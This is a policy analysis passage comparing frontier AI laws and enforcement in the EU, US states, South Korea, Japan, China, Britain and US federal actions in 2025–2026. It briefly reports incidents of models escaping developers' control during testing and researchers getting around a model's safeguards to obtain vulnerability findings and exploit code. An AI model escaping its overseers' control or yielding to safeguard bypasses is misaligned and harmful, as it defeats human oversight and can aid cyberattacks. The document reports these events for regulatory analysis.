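On 24 August the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, without naming the recipients. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions on their Article 55 duties. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that, according to Virkkunen, the Commission left out some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Developers may reasonably conclude that regular contact with the AI Office makes a formal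 request less likely, but nobody has published a rule on how much contact is enough.

In October the AI Office sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the July incidents after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models.

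The Act may not cover these incidents at all, a doubt that Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) also raised. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover an escape during a test. The exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither company planned to attack anyone.

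The Commission has a good answer in Article 55, which requires developers to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. If development were wholly exempt until a model is on the market, that word would add very little. It may also matter whether each model involved was already on sale when it escaped. Both readings are defensible, so a careful developer could not have known in June whether EU law governed the security of its test environments. The Code doesn't settle the point, because it can only explain duties that the Act imposes.

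Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic, and that these could open that month or be delayed until January. Its sources thought the incidents might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

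OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the whole Code, so a signature evidently does not protect a company after a serious incident. The episode also does not show that signatories fare worse than Meta, which has disclosed no comparable escape.

Developers could wait years for a final answer on whether the AI Act covers an escape from a test. Christoph's closest precedent is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and fined it in December 2025, the first fine under the law. At the same pace, developers would learn the Commission's view of the AI Act question around the end of 2028, and later still whether the Court of Justice agrees.

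## What do the statutes of American states and Asian countries require?

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers by statute and have no equivalent of the EU's Code of Practice. The statutes set the duties, and each developer supplies the details in its own safety framework. South Korea has a broader law with small fines, Japan relies on companies to cooperate, and China checks generative AI services before the public can use them.

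### Three state laws with a common core

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day, but its main duties do not apply until 2028. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that all three laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

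New York and Illinois copied California's two tiers. Every developer above the compute threshold must produce a transparency report, and those with large revenues must also produce a safety framework. Developers in both tiers must report critical safety incidents to the state, though the deadlines differ. A developer in the upper tier must also summarise its risk assessments in each transparency report. It must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. A developer may use its strongest model for its own research for months before selling it, so officials may first learn of a dangerous model from these summaries.

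| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendment signed 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Upper tier | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Every frontier developer publishes | Transparency report | Same | Same |
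| Upper tier also publishes | Framework and summaries of risk assessments | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle safety risks | None in the act | For staff who handle safety risks |
| Registration | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty (upper tier) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

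Only a state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. They are small for companies of this size, since $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier. A company that fails to register in New York or Illinois risks a separate penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Small differences in wording could matter more. California requires a framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* covers the same ten topics but requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A sentence promising to review risk assessments before each release might be enough for California but not for New York. Most companies will probably write one framework for the whole country, in which case New York's wording will set the level of detail.

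New York also gives a new office in its Department of Financial Services the power to write regulations. The office may consider further reporting and publication requirements, such as making developers send it their frameworks or publish information after an incident. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable general power.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) delays the framework requirement until 2028 but not the transparency report, so in 2027 a large developer must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This mismatch is probably harmless because California already requires a framework.

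Lawyers and scholars describe the three laws differently. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the Illinois law as an addition to an "emerging patchwork". Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's centre for regulatory studies, thinks the laws look deliberately coordinated, with Illinois adding audits to core requirements that all three share. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lends practical support to Dunne's view, since the firm expects companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest adjustments until the audits begin. Congress could still preempt all three laws.

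### Who can report a danger

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also let them report anonymously within the company and update them monthly on its investigation of their report.

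According to AGORA's copy of the text, an employee who goes to court only has to show that the disclosure contributed to a dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. The court can also award the employee's legal fees.

The definition of a covered employee is narrow, however. An engineer who trains models and happens to learn that a colleague skipped a safety test may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects the engineer for reporting a violation, but a model can be dangerous even if no one has broken the law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports critics' objections to late amendments that limited who is eligible.

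Illinois copied most of California's whistleblower rules but left out the ones on proof and legal fees. The Illinois act also seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts employees' reports "made under Section 30" from public-records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 covers something else. A court would probably read the act as legislators meant it, but an employee deciding whether to send a report might not want to rely on that.

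New York's legislators removed whistleblower protection from RAISE altogether, which CSIS calls a missed opportunity because such rules are cheap and effective.

### How the bills became lighter

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much more demanding. It would have required a shutdown capability, imposed duties on auditors, and made operators of large computing clusters check who their customers were. CSIS reports that experts thought even European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

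In his veto message, Governor Newsom wrote that the bill's focus on the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations and reserves its main duties for rich companies. His stated reason for the veto therefore does little to explain why he signed SB 53. Its lighter duties are a more obvious explanation.

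After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI policy, which experts published in June 2025. It favoured transparency, third-party evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, used its recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency law, as his *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced in July. SB 53 left out SB 1047's liability provisions. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the further weakening of SB 53 that summer to industry lobbying. A late change, however, widened the law by lowering the number of casualties in the definition of catastrophic risk from 100 to 50.

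GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the resulting approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering government to verify what they claim. The part about companies is accurate, but the part about verification overstates the government's power. SB 53 lets officials read companies' reports and sue over false ones, but does not itself let them inspect a model or demand the raw test results.

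New York moved in the same direction, but more abruptly. The bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after agreeing with legislators to amend it. The amendment replaced the whole text with one that closely resembles SB 53.

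Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. For more than three months before that, New York had a signed law that the governor expected to replace. The delay probably did developers little harm, since the law was not yet in force and they could read the planned amendment from 6 January. Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, found that the amendments brought the two laws closer together but left differences that could affect compliance.

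### The fate of independent checks

Mandatory third-party audits had the most uneven history of these provisions. SB 1047 would have required them annually. SB 53 initially had no audit requirement. Legislators added one in July 2025, in line with Newsom's report, but removed it before the final vote. CSIS found that the first version of New York's RAISE Act included an audit requirement, but it met fierce opposition and the signed text omitted it.

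In both states, a large developer must now describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how much they took part in assessing each model. A company could probably comply by writing that it uses outside testers "where this adds value", using none, and disclosing that it used none.

Illinois kept the requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. It applies from 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first enters the upper tier if that is later. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, but it may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

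The Illinois audit differs from third-party evaluation, although CSIS groups them together. An evaluator tests the model, for example by trying to make it break into a network, while the auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the act, including its duty to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework to get outside hacking tests before every release but skips them for one model out of three, the auditor must report the deviation, and the Attorney General could sue. If the company had promised outside tests only for models it considered risky, the auditor might have nothing to report, even though the same model went untested.

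The audit therefore checks a company's honesty more than its safety. It still improves on the laws of California and New York, under which nobody outside the company routinely learns whether it keeps its promises.

Auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins expects financial auditors to lack expertise in AI safety, and AI safety researchers to lack audit experience or enough independence. The act also requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which don't yet exist for frontier AI.

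The audit duty may have survived in Illinois partly because the industry changed its position. OpenAI, which had fought SB 1047, welcomed the Illinois audits in July 2026. CSIS warns that a similar provision in a Michigan bill could still be removed before the bill passes.

### What California may do next

California has since passed two laws on AI auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one. SB 813 creates a voluntary system of state-approved verification organisations, with criteria for approval due by May 2027 (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an audit under this law is relevant to liability but does not settle it. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a register from 2029.

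On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend by 16 November whether to go further, on subjects including compulsory verification, auditors based inside companies and shutdown powers. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 20 November that California had since presented proposals that included emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories. These were non-binding recommendations.

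Legislators introduced several bills on 7 December, and these too are only proposals:

- AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would place third-party auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).
- SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would limit how fast the largest developers can advance.
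- SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two main mechanisms in SB 27. The first caps the share of a developer's computing power that may go to frontier research and development. Under a hypothetical cap of 60 per cent, a company with 500,000 chips could use at most 300,000 of them for training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period after a developer last changes a model's weights. During that time the developer may sell, test or further train the model, but may not use it to automate research. The aim is to slow the process by which each model helps to build the next.

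SB 27 would also change the definition of a large developer to cover companies that spent over $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations. SB 53 does not cover a company that spends $1.5 billion on research and whose largest model took 5 × 10^25 operations, but SB 27 would subject that company to the strictest controls in the country.

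The bill's prospects are hard to judge. Its mechanisms would start on 1 April 2027, but Moses points out that a California bill normally takes effect the following January. An earlier start usually needs a two-thirds vote. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the state attorney general backs a bill on AI "speed limits", apparently this one. AB 1 looks more likely to pass. The speaker of the State Assembly is a co-author, and Mowshowitz (2026), who supports both bills, describes SB 27 in *RTFB* as much more aggressive.

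Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will decide whether to sign either bill. In September, CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026) found that neither candidate had committed to firm policies on AI safety.

### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, a year after its publication. It covers much more than frontier models. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI, label realistic synthetic images and recordings, and take extra care with "high-impact" systems in fields such as health care and lending. The law also applies to foreign companies whose AI affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative.

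Article 32 imposes the duty closest to those in the American laws. The developer of a very large system must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, run a system for responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The government's decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California, but the system must also use the most advanced technology and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. A developer can calculate its computation before training but can only guess how officials will judge the other two conditions. When the law took effect, the ministry knew of no model anywhere that met all three.

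Fines are capped at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The ministry can fine a developer for skipping its risk assessment only if the developer ignores an order to comply. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. The promise has no fixed end date, which makes it less useful for planning, so companies can rely on the grace period only until 22 January 2027 and have to guess whether it will last longer.

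Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, sets up a headquarters under the prime minister to plan national AI policy. Companies that develop or use AI must cooperate with the government's measures, but the act sets no penalties. It has no compute threshold and requires no safety framework. The government can investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give guidance and advice.

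The government must therefore rely on persuasion and whatever other laws apply. In January 2026, for example, the Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards after its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people. A large company may well comply with such a request to stay on good terms with officials, but it cannot tell from the act what they will request next.

### China's checks before launch

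China's rules come closest to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023, although they depend on who can use a service, not on the size of the model. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public there. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. In practice this includes nearly every public chatbot. By the end of 2024 the national internet regulator had registered 302 services.

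The assessment has unusually specific criteria. Under a technical document of February 2024, which has since become the basis of a national standard, a provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It draws at least 1,000 of them at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. In two separate tests, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of harmless ones. A provider whose model gives 870 acceptable answers out of 1,000 therefore knows that it has failed and by how much, which no developer can learn from SB 53 or the EU's AI Act.

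Most of the 31 risks that the questions cover concern what a model says, such as political content, discrimination or infringement of others' rights, so a perfect score would reveal little about whether the model could run a cyberattack. The pass marks are public, but officials also do their own checks. The Interim Measures set no deadline for the outcome of a security assessment, so a developer can prepare thoroughly and still not know its launch date.

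Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content with a notice that people can see or hear and with hidden data in the file. The legislature is not close to passing a unified AI law. Instead, it amended the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026, to call for stronger monitoring of AI risks, but the wording is too general for developers to know what they must do.

### Britain's missing bill

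The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful ones, and the new government repeated the plan in July 2024. It then postponed the bill several times and had not introduced it by the end of 2025. Developers work with the government's AI Security Institute by agreement, while existing regulators apply their own laws to AI. Having no law is convenient for developers in the short run, but they cannot prepare for a bill that ministers have promised and not published.

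### Where each law is most and least predictable

| Law | Best test | Worst test |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Scope: a compute figure and last year's revenue | Durability: legislators proposed far stricter rules within a year |
| New York RAISE Act | Consistency: the amendment copied most of California's text | Durability: an office can add publication duties by regulation |
| Illinois SB 315 | Timing: almost 18 months' notice of the audit | Content: auditors have no settled standard to apply |
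| South Korea | Enforcement: low fines, with an order first for safety duties | Scope: two of the three conditions depend on judgement |
| Japan | Enforcement: no penalties | Content: a duty to cooperate with measures not yet specified |
| China | Content: numerical pass marks | Enforcement: wide official discretion over launches |

Some of these judgements are close. SB 53 would rank last on content if the test were predictability for the public rather than for developers, because developers write their own frameworks. The law's vagueness is one reason California's legislators are already trying to replace parts of it. A stricter statute in 2025 might have given developers less freedom but a longer period without changes.

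## Why has United States federal policy been hard to predict?

The United States still has no federal statute on frontier AI, although Congress could pass one to replace the state laws and President Trump has urged it to. Between December 2025 and June 2026, the White House attacked state regulation, asked Congress for a light national standard, and then invited developers to submit their models for testing. Ten days after that invitation, the Commerce Department forced one of the leading models off the market.

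### What an executive order can do to state law

In *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order of 11 December 2025, Trump objected to a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes". Under the Constitution, acts of Congress and treaties override conflicting state laws, as do regulations that agencies make under powers Congress has given them. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, so this one did not and could not cancel any state law. California's SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order.

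Trump instead told officials to put pressure on the states in four ways:

- The Attorney General had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some federal broadband money, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants.
- The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws.
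- The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission had to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

All of these measures have legal limits. The task force has to persuade a judge, and Congress probably never gave the communications regulator power over AI models. A commentary in Tech Policy Press noted that executive orders do not bind the public and said this order would probably fail. Lawsuits can still work quickly, as xAI's case against Colorado did once the Justice Department joined it.

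The Commerce Department's list must include laws that may force developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Someone could argue that SB 53 does this, since it mostly requires developers to publish information. Developers would still have to comply until a court agreed. Even if California lost its broadband money, a developer there would still have to publish its safety framework.

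### The March recommendations

The order also called for a proposal to Congress, which the White House published on 20 March 2026. The *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and from penalising developers when other people use their models to break the law. States could keep general laws against fraud and general laws protecting consumers and children, as well as their zoning powers and rules for their own use of AI.

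The recommendations oppose creating any new federal body to write AI rules. Their only proposals on frontier models are that national security agencies should have the expertise to understand them and should plan for the risks in consultation with developers. They include no safety frameworks, compulsory tests or incident reports. If Congress had followed them exactly, it would have removed the main duties in SB 53 without replacing them. Developers could have complied with such a law very easily, but it might not have lasted beyond the first serious incident.

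### Voluntary testing under the June order

The administration's position began to change in April, after Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking abilities. CSIS reports that Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

The White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch President Trump sign an order on 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a few last-minute calls stopped the signing. The law firm Jones Walker identifies David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as one of the callers. Trump explained that the order got in the way of America's lead over China.

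The draft executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer shared it with other partners, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order that Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30 days.

That order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who will use it next.

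Developers can't calculate whether they have crossed a classified threshold, as they could with a compute threshold. They have to ask officials, who share their assessments "as appropriate". The timing of a public release is also uncertain, because the 30-day period ends when trusted partners get the model, and the order sets no length for the partner stage. A developer that handed over a model on 1 September could give it to partners on 1 October and still have no date for its public release.

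The framework was due by 1 August, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Latham & Watkins. It is not publicly clear whether the agencies met that deadline or have finished the work since. Outsiders might learn little even from a finished framework, because the benchmark behind it is secret.

### What CAISI's agreements require

CAISI had been testing models under agreements with developers long before the June order. Its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed the first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. These agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release, and the institute planned to suggest safety improvements in return. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in 2026. The tests focus on national security risks, including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis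 Wright Tremaine (2026).

No federal statute requires these tests or penalizes a developer for withholding a model. Lawyers writing on Mondaq think taking part in the June framework may be nearly compulsory in practice, because a company that refuses could face scrutiny on national security grounds.

Cooperating with the government gives developers little protection either. Anthropic tested the safeguards on its Fable 5 model with the US government and others in the weeks before launch, but the Commerce Department acted against the model three days after its release. After the dispute, Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to help them, computing power, and prompt warnings about serious ways to bypass the safeguards. These commitments don't set a deadline for the testers or a standard that a model must meet.

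### The directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release voluntarily, according to Capacity, a trade publication.

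At 5.21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic had known that officials were unhappy, but a software company in Berlin that had built its product on Fable got no warning.

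The letter was an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, a law and policy site, notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. This one cited a statute on interim controls for emerging technology and a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the regulation an odd basis for a ban on every foreign national.

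It is also unclear whether letting someone use a model exports anything. The customer in Berlin types a question and receives an answer, but the weights never leave Anthropic's servers. The department wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not release it. The essay suggests that officials might reply that a foreign rival could use enough answers to train its own model. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal framework at least plausible, because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technical information. But he notes that nobody had used export controls on access to an AI model before, and that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive, but the department withdrew the controls a week later, which probably leaves the question for another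 case.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. Sacks said that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had put its product before safety. Anthropic replied that many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that all eight models the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but it also reported that CAISI's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, a worldwide ban looks hard to justify.

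On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restored access to Mythos for about 100 approved American agencies and companies, including their foreign employees. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, though it also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments.

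Anthropic said throughout that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. It said the directive did not meet those criteria.

### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government limited OpenAI's release through a request, without a legal order, so the limit had no legal basis. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. In a memo quoted by Cybersecurity News (2026), Altman told staff that the government was "approving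 access customer by customer".

Most customers, in the United States and abroad, therefore waited about two weeks. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, security teams and "global partners".

CAISI tested the model further while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026) reports that the company said government leaders had given it a green light. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

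OpenAI had good reason to take the government's request seriously, even though the official is right that no law required it to wait. Anthropic had turned down a request earlier that month and then received an order. Altman supported government testing if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected it to go more smoothly for the next model. He may be right about OpenAI, which now knows what officials wanted. But he did not say what the "many changes" OpenAI made during the talks were, so a competitor learned almost nothing from the episode.

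### Few written rules or many

A government with few AI rules is fairly predictable for most companies because it leaves them alone, but much less so for the handful of developers whose models alarm officials. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

The European Commission has also left developers unsure how far its powers reach, but it works through formal steps that a company can anticipate. The American disputes ended much faster, after 18 days for Anthropic and about two weeks for OpenAI. A developer might reasonably prefer a short dispute to years of European proceedings, but only if it could be sure that the next one would also be short.

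Counting the rules is also misleading, because a government with no AI statute still has general powers. Officials used long, detailed export regulations for an untested purpose. In the June order, Trump stated that nothing in its section on testing authorises compulsory licensing. The White House official later cited this as a bar on licensing, but it means only that the section creates no such power. Officials kept any power they had under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one to impose a licence requirement.

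Jones Walker argued that the June framework resembles oversight but includes no power to stop a release. The government turned out to have that power under an export law. A statute that specified who can stop a release, on what evidence and for how long would make this power more predictable, even if officials used it more often. Rozenshtein also concluded that Congress would have to set standards and a process if the government wanted to switch models on and off.

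### Two bills with opposite answers on state law

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups objected, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

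On 23 July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill drawn from the same draft, with Trahan among the co-sponsors. It would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In their summary, the sponsors promised uniform national standards in place of a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the rewritten version Trahan announced in November would set only minimum federal standards.

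Under the June draft's three-year freeze, a developer could probably have ignored state requirements such as the four-monthly evaluations proposed in Massachusetts until the freeze ended. Under a federal floor, it would have to follow them as well as the federal rules. The freeze would have given developers a single set of rules, but only for a few generations of models, and nobody could have predicted what the states would do afterward. A floor would last longer but leave more unsettled, because any state could add to it at any time.

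By December 2026 neither bill had become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor. One of them would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, a description that matches the FRONTIER Act. In the same week, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation.

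The Democrats then won the November midterm elections. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects the new members to want much stricter rules but points out that a bill must survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

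## How far do the rules agree, and what must one developer do to meet them all?

While Congress debates a single rulebook, a developer that sells in several markets has to follow all the existing ones, which is easier the more they overlap. CSIS compared nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six were American state bills: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, and pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The others were the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's 2025 transparency proposal, which CSIS chose over other companies' frameworks because Anthropic wrote it for legislators.

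### What the nine texts share

All nine contain the four measures that the Seoul signatories promised: a safety framework, its publication at least in part, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Eight also cover protecting the model from theft (Anthropic's proposal doesn't), and seven protect whistleblowers.

The sample is too narrow to support CSIS's description of the four measures as an "emerging global baseline". Two-thirds of the texts come from American states, and New York and Illinois copied much of California's, so there are perhaps five independent texts. None of them is an Asian law, and Japan's act requires no safety framework.

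The texts also agree more on procedure than on outcomes. CSIS found no consensus among the states on whether a developer must hold back a model whose risk is too high. The EU's Code and the Seoul commitments both include a promise to do so, but New York deleted that requirement from RAISE.

The rules differ most in scope. According to CSIS, the EU's basic documentation duties start at 10^23 operations, far below the 10^25 that triggers the heaviest ones. The three state statutes start at 10^26. Michigan's bill sets its thresholds in dollars instead. It covers a model that cost over $5 million in computing if the developer spent over $100 million on computing for all its models in the past year. If computing became cheaper, a developer could fall outside Michigan's definition without changing its models.

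All the state bills cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model commits with little human control. Most also cover loss of control, and the EU adds harm to society. CSIS also contrasts the high casualty and damage figures in the states' definition of catastrophe with the EU's "serious incident", which can be a single death. The state definition mainly determines which risks a developer must assess, while the EU one determines what it must report, so the two aren't quite equivalent. But the contrast still holds, because the EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty figure either.

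### Did Europe export its rules?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. CSIS doubts that this effect explains the overlap and argues that the texts evolved together, through the same people and companies. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a group that drafted part of the EU's Code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another drafting group and co-wrote the expert report behind SB 53. The 10^26 threshold comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which CSIS thinks EU negotiators also used as a benchmark.

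The dates fit this account. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, before the EU or any American state had legislated on them, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). A California State Assembly committee traced SB 53 to the state's own expert report. European influence is still possible, because Bommasani worked on both the European and Californian efforts and could have carried ideas in either direction.

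The passages legislators copied are better evidence of the EU's influence on state laws. New York and Illinois took whole passages from California's law. No state has enacted the EU's lower threshold, its coverage of manipulation or its requirement for outside evaluators, which one would expect to find if state laws had followed the EU's.

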